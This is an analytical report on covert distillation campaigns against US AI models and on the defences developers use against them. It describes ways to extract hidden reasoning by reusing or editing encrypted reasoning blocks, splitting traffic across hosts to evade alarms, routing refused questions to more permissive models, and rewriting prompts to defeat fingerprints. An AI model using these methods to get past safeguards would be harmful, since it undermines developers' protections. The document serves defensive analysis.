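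OpenAI's September case involved even fewer requests, spread across thousands of users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that activity began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern from more than 4,000 users, or about four requests per user over the two days. OpenAI then found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, and says it had fully disrupted the activity by 28 July. Part of the traffic came through other providers' services. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI worked with those providers to disrupt the accounts, but did not say how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

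### How the companies identified the culprits

Finding a campaign is easier than establishing who ran it. In February Anthropic said it had high confidence in attributing three campaigns to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, based on internet addresses, the technical data attached to requests, and shared infrastructure. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The request data led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. It detected that campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

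These grounds differ in strength. Data that leads to a named employee is strong evidence, if Anthropic has read it correctly. A match with a product plan is weaker, since many developers want to improve their models' programming skills at the same time. Network evidence can also point to the wrong customer, because transfer stations serve competing companies. According to Anthropic, some accounts in Alibaba's second pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who links such accounts by their payment cards has found the reseller but needs other evidence to identify the buyer.

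Outsiders can check very little of this. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for linking a core cluster in its July case to people associated with Moonshot. OpenAI told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information for security reasons. That is reasonable, since a distiller who learns which mistake exposed a campaign will avoid it next time, but readers have to take the attribution on trust.

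There is some indirect support. OpenAI saw operators copy encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and get the model there to write it out. Anthropic reports much the same technique in the campaigns it attributes to Moonshot and DeepSeek. The technique doesn't identify anyone by itself, because independent researchers were testing a related attack on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July. OpenAI also published its attribution after Anthropic did, so the two attributions may not be independent.

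The US agencies' broader advisory names Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies took billions of tokens from American models and spread their operations over several providers to avoid detection at any single point. They date DeepSeek's collection for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025. Those dates and the list of models DeepSeek supposedly used cannot both be right as stated, because the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had also released R1 in January 2025, before the stated collection period ended, though the agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3.

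The divided evidence may explain a second discrepancy. NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's. If Moonshot reached Fable through a cloud platform or bought transcripts, Anthropic could easily have missed the connection. Neither document gives this explanation, and a mistake in one of them would explain the difference equally well.

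### What the accused have answered

Moonshot issued its denial about Kimi K3 in July, before Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had passed customers' requests to Claude and before OpenAI described the extraction attempts. China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the US agencies on 9 September, the day after their advisory. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the ministry said the accusations had no basis in fact or law and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique.

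The defence of the technique does not address the main complaint, which is about false accounts and evasion of access rules. The ministry's factual objection carries more weight, because the accusers have published their conclusions and selected details but not the underlying records. Still, Anthropic's claims are unusually specific, with dates, account numbers and descriptions of individual customers' projects, and a general denial does not answer them. Just Security reports that OpenAI, in its memo to the House committee on China, also specifically accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to access American models.

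### What pooling the counts would reveal

Dividing a campaign among companies helps to hide it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose four hosts of equal size each count a certain kind of suspicious request every day. The innocent count at each host varies around its average with a standard deviation of σ, and an alarm sounds when the count is 3σ above average. A distiller that sent 8σ extra requests in a day to one host would far exceed that threshold, but splitting them equally among the four adds only 2σ at each, and on a typical day no alarm sounds.

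Now suppose the hosts add their counts together. The extra requests again come to 8σ. The innocent variation grows too, but less than fourfold, because a busy day at one host is often a quiet day at another. When the counts vary independently their variances add, so the total has a variance of 4σ² and a standard deviation of 2σ. Measured against that, the excess is

8σ / 2σ = 8/√4 = 4 standard deviations,

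which is above the alarm. More generally, an excess of E standard deviations split over n hosts gives E/n at each host and E/√n in the pooled count. With these numbers, a distiller could stay below the separate alarms by using three hosts, but would need eight to stay below the pooled one.

Because the counts vary randomly, the separate alarms sometimes catch the campaign and the pooled alarm sometimes misses it. If the counts follow a normal distribution, each separate alarm has a 16% chance of sounding on a day when the campaign is running, and the chance that at least one of the four sounds is about 50%. The pooled alarm has an 84% chance of sounding. It also produces fewer false alarms, sounding on about 0.13% of days without a campaign, compared with 0.54% for the four separate alarms combined.

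A host could get the same benefit alone by adding up its own counts over several days. Four days at 2 standard deviations each also combine to 4 standard deviations, if each day's variation is independent of the others. So for a campaign that lasts months, as Alibaba's allegedly did, pooling mainly makes detection faster. A short campaign might go unnoticed without pooling. The surge that OpenAI described lasted two days, in which a single host in the example would reach only 2.8 standard deviations.

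Pooling works this well only if innocent traffic varies independently from host to host, and often it won't. A popular new coding tool may send the same templated prompts to every provider, or customers may rush to compare rival models after a major release. If the correlation between each pair of hosts is ρ, the pooled excess falls to 4/√(1+3ρ). It drops below the alarm threshold once ρ passes about 0.26, and if the hosts are perfectly correlated it is 2, the same as for one host alone. The problem may be worst when distillers are busiest, since MiniMax switched so much of its traffic within a day of a new Claude model's release. Traffic can also be negatively correlated, as when an outage sends one host's customers to another. Their combined traffic is then steadier than either host's own, and pooling works better than the simple formula suggests.

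The hosts also have to count the same kind of request for their combined totals to be useful. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu had another American developer's leading model solve cybersecurity challenges and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. One host would have seen requests to solve challenges, and the other mostly requests to grade answers. Adding their totals would not have revealed much, because neither kind of request need have been unusually common. To connect the two, someone would have had to notice that solutions produced by one company's model were being submitted to the other's for grading.

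## Why one developer's defences are not enough

A developer can strengthen its own defences without waiting for its rivals, and Anthropic and OpenAI both did so in 2026. In October, Anthropic reported that distillers were collecting 90 to 99% less data from Claude than before. In November, OpenAI reported that the success rate of attacks on its models' protected reasoning had fallen from 54.0% to 0.2% in an internal test. These are large improvements, but a distiller can respond by trying a different kind of request, an older model or another company.

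### What the two companies changed

Both companies had a similar weak point. A model needs its earlier reasoning in a long conversation, but the companies don't want customers to read it. They therefore send the reasoning to the customer as an encrypted block, which the company's system can decrypt but the customer can't, and the customer's software returns the block with the next request. Distillers copied blocks into new conversations and also edited the earlier messages to make the model write out the contents. Tom's Hardware reports that the independent researchers who tested a related attack in July gave a leading model's block to a weaker model from the same company.

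The main change on Claude, described in Anthropic's developer notice *Preserved thinking*, is that the API now checks whether each block of Claude's earlier reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If anything differs, the API returns an error. A developer can choose to drop the block instead, but Claude then answers without that reasoning and may use many more tokens. On four recent models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. A distiller who loses one set of accounts therefore cannot carry its stored reasoning over to the next. That would have hampered Alibaba, which had a second pool of accounts ready when Anthropic banned the first.

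The checks also cover customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, where Anthropic may see little of the traffic. But on four of the six models with preserved thinking, the checks apply only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026. Anthropic began with new accounts because it finds most distillation there. However, it also reports that transfer stations use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, and some of those keys presumably belong to older accounts.

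Anthropic added a two-stage classifier that looks for direct and indirect attempts to extract reasoning, and it now closes networks of fake accounts faster. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes less than two hours after a campaign began. Since 24 September it has also charged for some blocked requests, a measure aimed at distillers who search for a weakness by trial and error. Anthropic describes one company that sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, but the company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

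OpenAI has made similar changes. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains its models on attacks that once succeeded, so that the models refuse requests for hidden reasoning but still answer ordinary requests for an explanation. Classifiers check the request, the output and the values that a model passes to software tools, where reasoning can leak even when the answer reveals nothing. GPT-6.2 discards its reasoning if someone alters the conversation that came before it, and older models can no longer read a newer model's reasoning. Investigators also look for linked accounts and close them in groups, at a rate of thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

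The joint advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI also recommends that developers subtly alter answers when they suspect distillation, to make the data less valuable. It reports that distillers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A legitimate customer wrongly suspected of distillation would probably have no such checks and would get worse answers.

### What the figures measure

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) bases its figure of a 90 to 99% fall on "early evidence". The figure measures how many reasoning tokens distillers extracted, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so an undetected technique would make the fall look bigger than it was. As KultureGeek points out, the figure covers Anthropic's own platform and does not show whether distillers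 have gone to other providers. The count would fall whether they had switched providers or stopped distilling.

Even a 99% fall in reasoning tokens can leave a distiller with plenty of data. Alibaba's campaign produced 151 million exchanges between May and July, and its software told Claude in each request to write out its reasoning. If useful exchanges fell in proportion to the reasoning tokens, a campaign of that size would still yield 1.5 to 15 million, more than the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. The same reduction would hurt a smaller campaign more. Zhipu passed 770,609 exchanges through its reasoning pipeline in ten days, and would be left with about 8,000 to 77,000.

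OpenAI's figures come from a staged test in which six AI models played the attacker. The models had only the information available to an outside user, and changed their methods in response to the target's replies. Asianet Newsable reports results for two kinds of attack. When the attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request, they succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, as OpenAI first protected it, but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, their success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

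The headline figure exaggerates the change for a distiller who can choose between the two attacks. If each attempt costs the same and succeeds as often as in the test, recovering one passage from an earlier request now takes 500 attempts, up from about two, a 270-fold increase. But the distiller could attack the current request instead, which takes about 111 attempts per passage. The cheapest method therefore costs 60 times as much as before, which is still a considerable obstacle.

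OpenAI changed the model and the safeguards together, so the test does not show how much each contributed. The results are also averages over the six attackers, and the best of them may have done better than that. An average matters less if a distiller can reuse a successful attack. If 0.2% of 12,000 different techniques worked, the distiller would have 24 to use until OpenAI noticed. Fast bans and charges for blocked requests may therefore matter as much as a low success rate. OpenAI has not published how often its new safeguards block legitimate requests, while Anthropic puts its classifier's false positive rate below 0.1%.

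Neither set of results covers ordinary answers, which customers must still receive. A distiller can train on those answers or use the teacher to grade its student's work. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI's February memo to the House committee on China described Chinese developers moving beyond extracting reasoning to processes that combine generating data, cleaning it and training on preferences (judgements about which answers are better). The *CoT-Proxy* experiments, in which students learned a good deal from summaries of reasoning, also suggest that a distiller without access to the full reasoning can still learn from summaries.

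These defences cost Anthropic sales. The Tribune reports that the company turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, but doesn't say how much revenue. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, the loss would be $5 million per trillion tokens. Anthropic might not have kept all of that money, since the networks often paid with stolen cards. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic also doesn't know how long its defences will hold against new techniques.

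### Do distillers move to the weakest provider?

OpenAI also argued in the February memo that one company strengthening its protections is not enough, because distillers will turn to the provider with the weakest ones. This would be an example of what criminologists call displacement, where crime moves elsewhere when one target becomes harder to attack. The claim is plausible, but there is little public evidence for it.

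Zhipu's attempt to collect cyber skills for GLM-5.3 is the best-documented case. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, and gave up after Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. This account is somewhat awkward for Anthropic, since Opus 4.6 is its own model. If Anthropic has read the employees' intentions correctly, the switch is what OpenAI predicted.

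A case from biology shows how software can switch automatically between developers' models. Anthropic found a platform that gave virologists and other life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. When Claude would refuse a sensitive question, the platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Its developers wrote a test that failed if such a question reached Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform in May, and the operator was back within days. These users wanted answers rather than training data, but a distiller could use the same kind of software. NSA, CISA and FBI say distillers' systems already switch automatically between routes when a provider blocks them. Those routes may lead to the same model, though, so this is only weak evidence that distillers move between developers.

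Distillers consider how good a model is, as well as how weakly it is defended. MiniMax switched quickly to a new Claude model, apparently because it was better. The agencies say Chinese companies try to collect the best capabilities of each American model.

The timing of the campaigns doesn't show whether Anthropic's defences pushed distillers to other companies. OpenAI closed many more accounts over the summer, but Anthropic was recording enormous volumes of distillation in the same months and did not introduce preserved thinking until the end of August. Distillation seems to have been growing at both companies. However, some traffic may have moved earlier in the year, when Anthropic strengthened its classifiers at the launch of Fable 5. A better test would compare the number of attempts on OpenAI and Google before and after 31 August, allowing for new models and better detection. Neither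 company has published these figures, and Anthropic cannot work them out from its own records.

Attackers can also switch between one developer's products. Opus 4.6, Zhipu's fallback, is not on Anthropic's list of models with preserved thinking. Tom's Hardware reports that after the July campaign, OpenAI still had to bring partner-hosted versions of its models up to the level of protection on its own service. A developer with strong defences on its newest model may therefore lose much of the same material through an older model or a partner.

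This evidence suggests that distillers weigh how well a model is protected against how good it is, and that at least one accepted an older model to avoid strong safeguards. Other companies' defences therefore matter, but the evidence does not show that distillers always go to the weakest provider.

### Second-hand distillation

A distiller can avoid every American provider by distilling a student model that someone else has already trained. If one company covertly distils Claude and publishes the new model's weights, a second company can download them, run the model on its own computers and train another student on its outputs. The second company needs no false accounts, faces no usage limits and has no contract with Anthropic.

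The second student can learn only what the first one learned, including its mistakes, but the second company has much better access to its teacher. It can read all the reasoning the open-weight model writes. It can also record the model's probabilities for each possible next word, as in Hinton's original method.

This kind of distillation is common and often done openly. Lambert notes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and that the Olmo models he helps to build were trained using a mixture of open and closed models. If the Chinese models contain skills taken from Claude, Nvidia has probably acquired some of those skills without sending Anthropic any requests, though it would be hard to say how much, or to blame Nvidia for it.

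American developers also publish open-weight models. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released to the public, so no API defence could have prevented that distillation.

One successful distillation campaign can be enough to undermine a developer's defences. Alibaba, for instance, has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, and Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train recent ones. Once such a model is public, blocking the next distiller at the API achieves less. Defences still delay the spread of a model's capabilities, because someone has to collect the data, train the first student model and release it before anyone else can benefit. They also protect whatever the first student failed to learn.

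### Defence as a weakest-link game

Economists have studied similar problems since Jack Hirshleifer's *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds a sea wall on their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so that wall's height determines how safe everyone is, and building the others any higher adds no protection.

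A simple game with invented numbers applies the idea to distillation. Two developers, A and B, have equally good models, and a distiller needs only one of them. Defence costs a developer 2. A leak from either model costs each developer 5, because both then face the same new competitor. Each cell of the table shows A's result first.

| | B defends | B does not defend |
|---|---|---|
| **A defends** | −2, −2 | −7, −5 |
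| **A does not defend** | −5, −7 | −5, −5 |

If B defends, A should defend as well, since losing 2 is better than losing 5. If B does not, A should not either, since it would pay 2 for defence and still lose 5 to the leak. The same reasoning applies to B. Two outcomes are therefore stable, because neither company gains by changing course alone when both defend or when neither does. Both companies prefer the outcome in which both defend, but they can get stuck in the one in which neither does.

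This differs from the usual story of free-riding, in which someone enjoys protection that others pay for. Here a developer that stays undefended gets no benefit from its rival's spending. Hirshleifer found that people have much less incentive to shirk in weakest-link problems for this reason. What each developer needs is assurance that the other will defend too. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B defends. Defending costs A an expected 2 + 5(1 − p), and not defending costs 5, so A should defend if

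2 + 5(1 − p) < 5, or p > 0.4.

The more developers there are, the more confident A must be that each of the others will defend, because the distiller can copy any model left undefended. With four equally good developers, A needs all three of the others to defend. If they decide independently and each defends with probability q, A should defend only if q³ > 0.4, so q must exceed about 0.74. With ten developers, q must exceed 0.90.

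Published results could provide some of this assurance, but the current ones are hard to compare because Anthropic measured reasoning extracted from real traffic, while OpenAI measured the success of simulated attacks. B could judge A's defences much better if both were tested against the same attacks. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI recommends developers keep a record of successful attacks and test them again whenever they update their safeguards. Companies could build a common test from such records, though they would have to keep the attacks away from distillers.

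#### When a company has little to lose

Assurance is not enough if one of the companies loses much less from a leak. Replace B with a cloud platform that hosts A's model. Defence still costs the platform 2, but a leak costs it only 1, since it can sell access to whichever models are popular. The platform will not defend, whatever A does, because it would spend 2 to avoid losing 1. A then has no reason to defend either. A loses 5 and the platform loses 1, a total of 6, although both could have defended for a total of 4.

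Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) gives a general version of this result. When safety depends on whoever makes the least effort, the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how safe the whole system is. In the example, that ratio is 5/2 for the developer and 1/2 for the platform, so the platform's choice determines the system's safety.

A could pay the platform to defend. If A is certain to defend, any payment above 1 would persuade the platform, and A gains from any payment below 3. A payment of 2 would cut A's loss from 5 to 4 and the platform's from 1 to 0. Alternatively, a contract or a law could penalise the platform for failing to defend. A penalty above 2 would make defence the platform's better choice even if it doubted that A would defend. A would then defend in its own interest, without any penalty.

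Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal examined this kind of knock-on effect in *Interdependent Security* (2003), using airline baggage as one example. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags may still load a bomb in luggage transferred from a careless airline, so each has less reason to invest in screening if the others don't. But persuading one or a few companies to invest can make it worthwhile for the rest. A government or a group of developers might therefore be able to concentrate on the few platforms whose failure to invest would otherwise discourage the others.

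Displaced sales can make the problem worse. When A blocks a distiller, the distiller may take its money to B. Suppose B earns an extra g when it alone is undefended. B then gets −5 + g by staying open and −2 by defending, so it prefers to stay open if g is greater than 3. The same is true of A, so neither company will defend even if it trusts the other to do so, and both lose 5. Reassurance cannot solve that problem, but penalties or binding agreements might. At the token prices assumed earlier, the sales at stake are probably small compared with what a leading developer could lose to a strong new competitor. They may matter more to resellers and platforms, which have less to fear from that competitor.

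### When one model cannot replace another

The basic game assumes that a distiller can get everything it wants from either developer. The agencies' observation that distillers seek out each model's best features suggests that it can't. Suppose instead that each developer loses 5 if its own model leaks, but only a fraction s of that if it defends and its rival's model leaks. A developer that defends alone then loses 2 + 5s. If s is below 0.6, this is less than the 5 it would lose by not defending, and it should defend whatever its rival does.

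| Share of the loss that a rival's leak causes (s) | Result of defending alone | Result of not defending | Best choice if the rival is undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −7 | −5 | Do not defend |
| 60% | −5 | −5 | Either |
| 20% | −3 | −5 | Defend |

Coordination matters less as the models become more distinct. If s is 20%, a developer that defends alone loses 3, and its rival's defence would reduce that loss by only 1. The rival has its own reasons to defend anyway.

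Developers may also be unequal. Suppose a leak from developer A's leading model costs each developer 5, while a leak from developer B's weaker model costs each of them 1. A will defend even if B does not, because defending cuts its loss from 5 to 3. B then has no reason to follow, since defence would cost it 2 and save it 1. B is now a free-rider in the ordinary sense, as A's spending protects it from the more damaging leak. But forcing B to defend would leave their combined loss at 4 and only move 1 of it from A to B.

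The real value of s probably varies by skill. Several leading models write good code and can grade routine answers, so a distiller who wants help with those tasks has alternatives. A capability that only one model has is harder to replace. Zhipu's case is somewhere in between. It turned to other models because of Fable's safeguards, and GLM-5.3 still came close to Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's browser tests. That might mean the substitutes were good enough, or that Zhipu's own training accounted for most of the model's performance.

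Restricting a single subject may also protect less than it seems to. Anthropic reports from its own research that distilled reasoning can strengthen a student's dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject. A distiller blocked by Fable's cyber safeguards could therefore still gain some cyber capability by collecting ordinary programming work from another developer's model. For skills that spread this way, s is higher than a comparison of the models' cyber scores alone would suggest.

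Anthropic and OpenAI's behaviour suggests that they don't see their models as perfect substitutes. Both invested in defence, and Anthropic gave up sales, although neither could be sure that the other providers would do the same. In the basic game, this would be a mistake if they thought the others were unlikely to follow, but it makes sense if each has something distinctive to protect. They also had other reasons to act, since closing networks of fake accounts reduces payment fraud and other misuse as well as distillation. A developer would therefore pay for some of these defences even if no one were trying to copy its models.

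## Sharing warning signs between developers

When Anthropic closes a distiller's accounts, the distiller's accounts at OpenAI and Google stay open unless someone tells those companies what to look for. In February 2026 Anthropic called for "rapid, coordinated action" by companies and policymakers. The US agencies' September advisory also urged developers to share information across the industry, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. The largest American developers could already share such information through the Frontier Model Forum.

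### What the Forum's members share

Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards); threats, including suspected attackers and their methods; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement's stated purpose is to manage risks to national security and public safety.

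Covert distillation fits fairly well under "threats", which include unauthorised access to a model. A trick for extracting hidden reasoning could also count as a flaw. Losing customers to a cheaper rival does not fit any category. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all limited to safety and security. A member may use a rival's tip to improve its detection systems, but would struggle to justify using it in a lawsuit over lost revenue. Developers can therefore use the argument that distilled models lose their teachers' safeguards to bring a partly commercial grievance within the agreement.

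Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun using the Forum to detect distillation. OpenAI confirmed its participation, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to Hindustan Times's version of the article. Some coordination may have begun earlier, because OpenAI's memo to Congress and Google's report on extraction are both dated 12 February, and Anthropic's disclosure and the Forum's brief on distillation both came out on 23 February.

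Bloomberg's sources said that uncertainty about antitrust rules was still limiting what the companies shared. Asianet Newsable reports that by November, OpenAI was sharing "indicators of compromise" (traces that attackers leave behind) with other model providers.

The public knows very little about the results. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* says that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum's May brief says that the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies. Neither document reports how many indicators members shared, how quickly they arrived or how many accounts members closed because of them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which assesses AI companies' safety practices, had already found the details of implementation unclear. Outsiders cannot tell whether members share information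 about distillation through a live feed, at occasional meetings or in some other way between the two.

### Who takes part

The Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the three largest cloud platforms. All six members are party to the general agreement, according to the *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to a House subcommittee in June. But Bloomberg named only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as sharing information on distillation. If Amazon stays out, that effort will lack the company best placed to recognise a distillation campaign on Bedrock.

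xAI is a more obvious gap. CNAS noted in June that it was not a member, and there is no public sign that it has joined since. In September the news list on the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page showed no new member after Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024. Distillers have reason to use xAI's models, and the US agencies name its Grok models among the targets, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

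xAI, which merged with SpaceX in February, could probably meet the Forum's technical standard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model in wide use for at least a year. Musk has described Grok 4.5 as comparable to Anthropic's Claude Opus, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page also asks for a proven commitment to safety, which leaves more room for argument. And OpenAI may not want to explain how it catches distillers to a company whose founder has admitted partly distilling OpenAI's models.

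CNAS would also include aggregators such as OpenRouter, but only for this purpose. Aggregators need continued access to American models, so they have a reason to share the records that link a customer's requests. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

### One indicator from detection to feedback

Much has to happen between one company's suspicion and another's action. In a hypothetical case, developer A notices 300 new accounts that send the same long grading instructions day and night, mostly through a few relay addresses. The agencies' advisory lists use without idle periods as a sign of distillation, along with new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once. But a business that runs automated jobs overnight also produces constant traffic, and an eager new customer may hit the limit in a day. A's investigators have to link the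 accounts and find a common purpose. They could easily miss a campaign as thinly spread as Moonshot's alleged relay.

Before developer A warns developer B, it has to remove personal data. The prompts may contain a stranger's medical notes, and a relay address may belong to a household that doesn't know a distiller is using its connection. Removing too little exposes these people's data to another company, but removing too much leaves B with a warning such as "watch for grading requests", which is too vague to search for.

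Replacing an internet address with a hash, a short code calculated from it, does little to hide an address in the older format, which is still widely used. That format has only about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so anyone can hash them all and look up the match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents outsiders from doing this, but any member with the key still can. Private set intersection, a cryptographic method, gives better protection because it lets two companies find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest.

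A developer that shares a warning sign also has to say how sure it is. STIX, the standard format for exchanging cyber threat data, includes a confidence score from 0 to 100 and an optional expiry date. A score of 70 means little if the developer receiving it uses the scale differently. The Frontier Model Forum has started work on a related problem. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* sets out a way to rate how dangerous a jailbreak is, and the Forum will test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. A confidence scale for distillation would need the same test.

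The label should also record the source of the evidence. Otherwise, B might flag an account only because it matches A's indicator, and A might then mistake B's report for independent confirmation.

Some indicators go out of date quickly. CNAS reports that transfer stations replace blocked relays faster than companies can update their blocklists, so an address that spends a week in legal review may be useless. The wording of the grading instructions could stay useful for longer. In *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), the security analyst David Bianco argued that attackers can easily change addresses but find it much harder to change how they work. Wider circulation also makes it more likely that a distiller will obtain A's message and learn which accounts to abandon.

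B then searches its own traffic. Suppose it has 10 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to the campaign. The fingerprint of the instructions matches 80% of the campaign's accounts and only 0.01% of innocent ones. B would flag 800 campaign accounts and about 1,000 innocent accounts, so more than half of its matches would be wrong.

B therefore needs evidence of its own. Suppose it looks for round-the-clock use, which it finds in half of the flagged campaign accounts and 1% of the flagged innocent ones. That leaves 400 campaign accounts and 10 innocent accounts, but misses the campaign's other 600 accounts. The check works this well only if innocent users who match the fingerprint are no more likely than others to be active all night. If a popular grading tool uses the same instructions and runs overnight, B could block that tool's customers.

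B can respond by asking for proof of identity, lowering usage limits or closing accounts. The agencies also suggest quietly switching suspected operators to a less capable model, as Help Net Security reports. An innocent customer would have trouble appealing, because nobody would have told them about the switch. B can also spoil an investigation by banning suspected accounts while A is still trying to identify the operator.

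Finally, B should tell A how many of the matches were correct. B has little incentive to do this once it has dealt with its own accounts, and the number may reveal something about its business. But without such reports, A cannot identify and withdraw a bad indicator, and other companies will go on using it.

### Fingerprints of prompts

The text of the instructions is probably the most useful thing developer A has found, but sending it to developer B could expose customer data. A fingerprint of the text lets B search for the same text without receiving a readable copy.

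The simplest fingerprint is an exact hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a text of any length into 256 bits. The same text always produces the same bits, but changing a single character changes about half of them, so the hashes of two almost identical prompts look unrelated. An exact hash of the whole request would fail even if the distiller made no effort to evade it, because each request contains a new answer to grade. Companies would have to hash only the fixed instructions. They could ignore differences in capitals and spacing, but changing a single word would still prevent a match.

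Andrei Broder's *On the Resemblance and Containment of Documents* (1997) describes a more tolerant method. It divides each text into overlapping runs of words. A 200-word text contains 196 runs of five words, if none repeats. The similarity of texts A and B is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of distinct runs in the two together:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Replacing one word in the middle changes five runs, so the two versions share 191 of 201 runs and J is 0.95. Replacing every tenth word, starting with the fifth, changes 100 runs and reduces J to 96/296, or 0.32. If a language model rewrites the whole passage, J may fall close to zero.

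To estimate J without exchanging the runs themselves, the companies can apply the same hash function to every run and keep only the lowest value for each text. Each run in the combined set is equally likely to produce the lowest value, so the probability that both texts have the same lowest value is J. Repeating this with 128 different hash functions gives each text a fingerprint of 128 numbers, and the proportion that match is an estimate of J. When J is 0.95, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 128), or about 0.02, which is accurate enough to recognise a lightly edited template.

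Catching a complete rewrite requires an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings even if they share few words. But an embedding can also reveal the text. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), John Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly from their embeddings.

Embeddings also produce more false matches with innocent users. A teacher who asks a model to mark essays against a rubric and explain each mark is making much the same request as a distiller. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every distillation method in its February brief also has benign uses.

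Even an exact hash lets people test guesses. An employee at B who suspects A's customer sent a particular text can hash it and look for a match. A distiller with a copy of the fingerprints can keep rewriting its prompts until none of them match.

Some traffic has no template to fingerprint, such as the customer questions that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded to Claude. Prompt fingerprints also would not have connected the solving and grading halves of Zhipu's alleged campaign. Fingerprints of the models' outputs might have connected them, by matching one model's solutions to the grading requests sent to the other. But both models' developers would have had to fingerprint enormous numbers of answers, and the matches could also have included the many ordinary programmers who ask one model to check another's code.

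### The terrorism database as a model

CNAS proposes a shared database like that of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. When a GIFCT member finds a terrorist image or video, it can add a hash of the file to the database. Other members can then look for copies on their own services, and each decides whether to remove them. The database uses hashes that can still match a file after changes such as resizing. CNAS proposes that AI companies store hashes of suspicious signs in the same way, and argues that similar hashes from different companies would indicate a distillation campaign.

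Many of the matches would come from popular programming tools, so members would need a list of harmless templates to exclude before they could treat a match as a warning sign.

A moderator can watch a video and decide whether it belongs in the database, but a grading prompt is harmless in itself and becomes suspicious because of the number of accounts sending it and the people behind them. To judge a match, B would need information about those accounts, which is more sensitive than a hash. GIFCT also started from an outside standard, building much of its database around groups on the United Nations' terrorism sanctions list, whereas AI companies would have to agree on what counts as evidence of a campaign.

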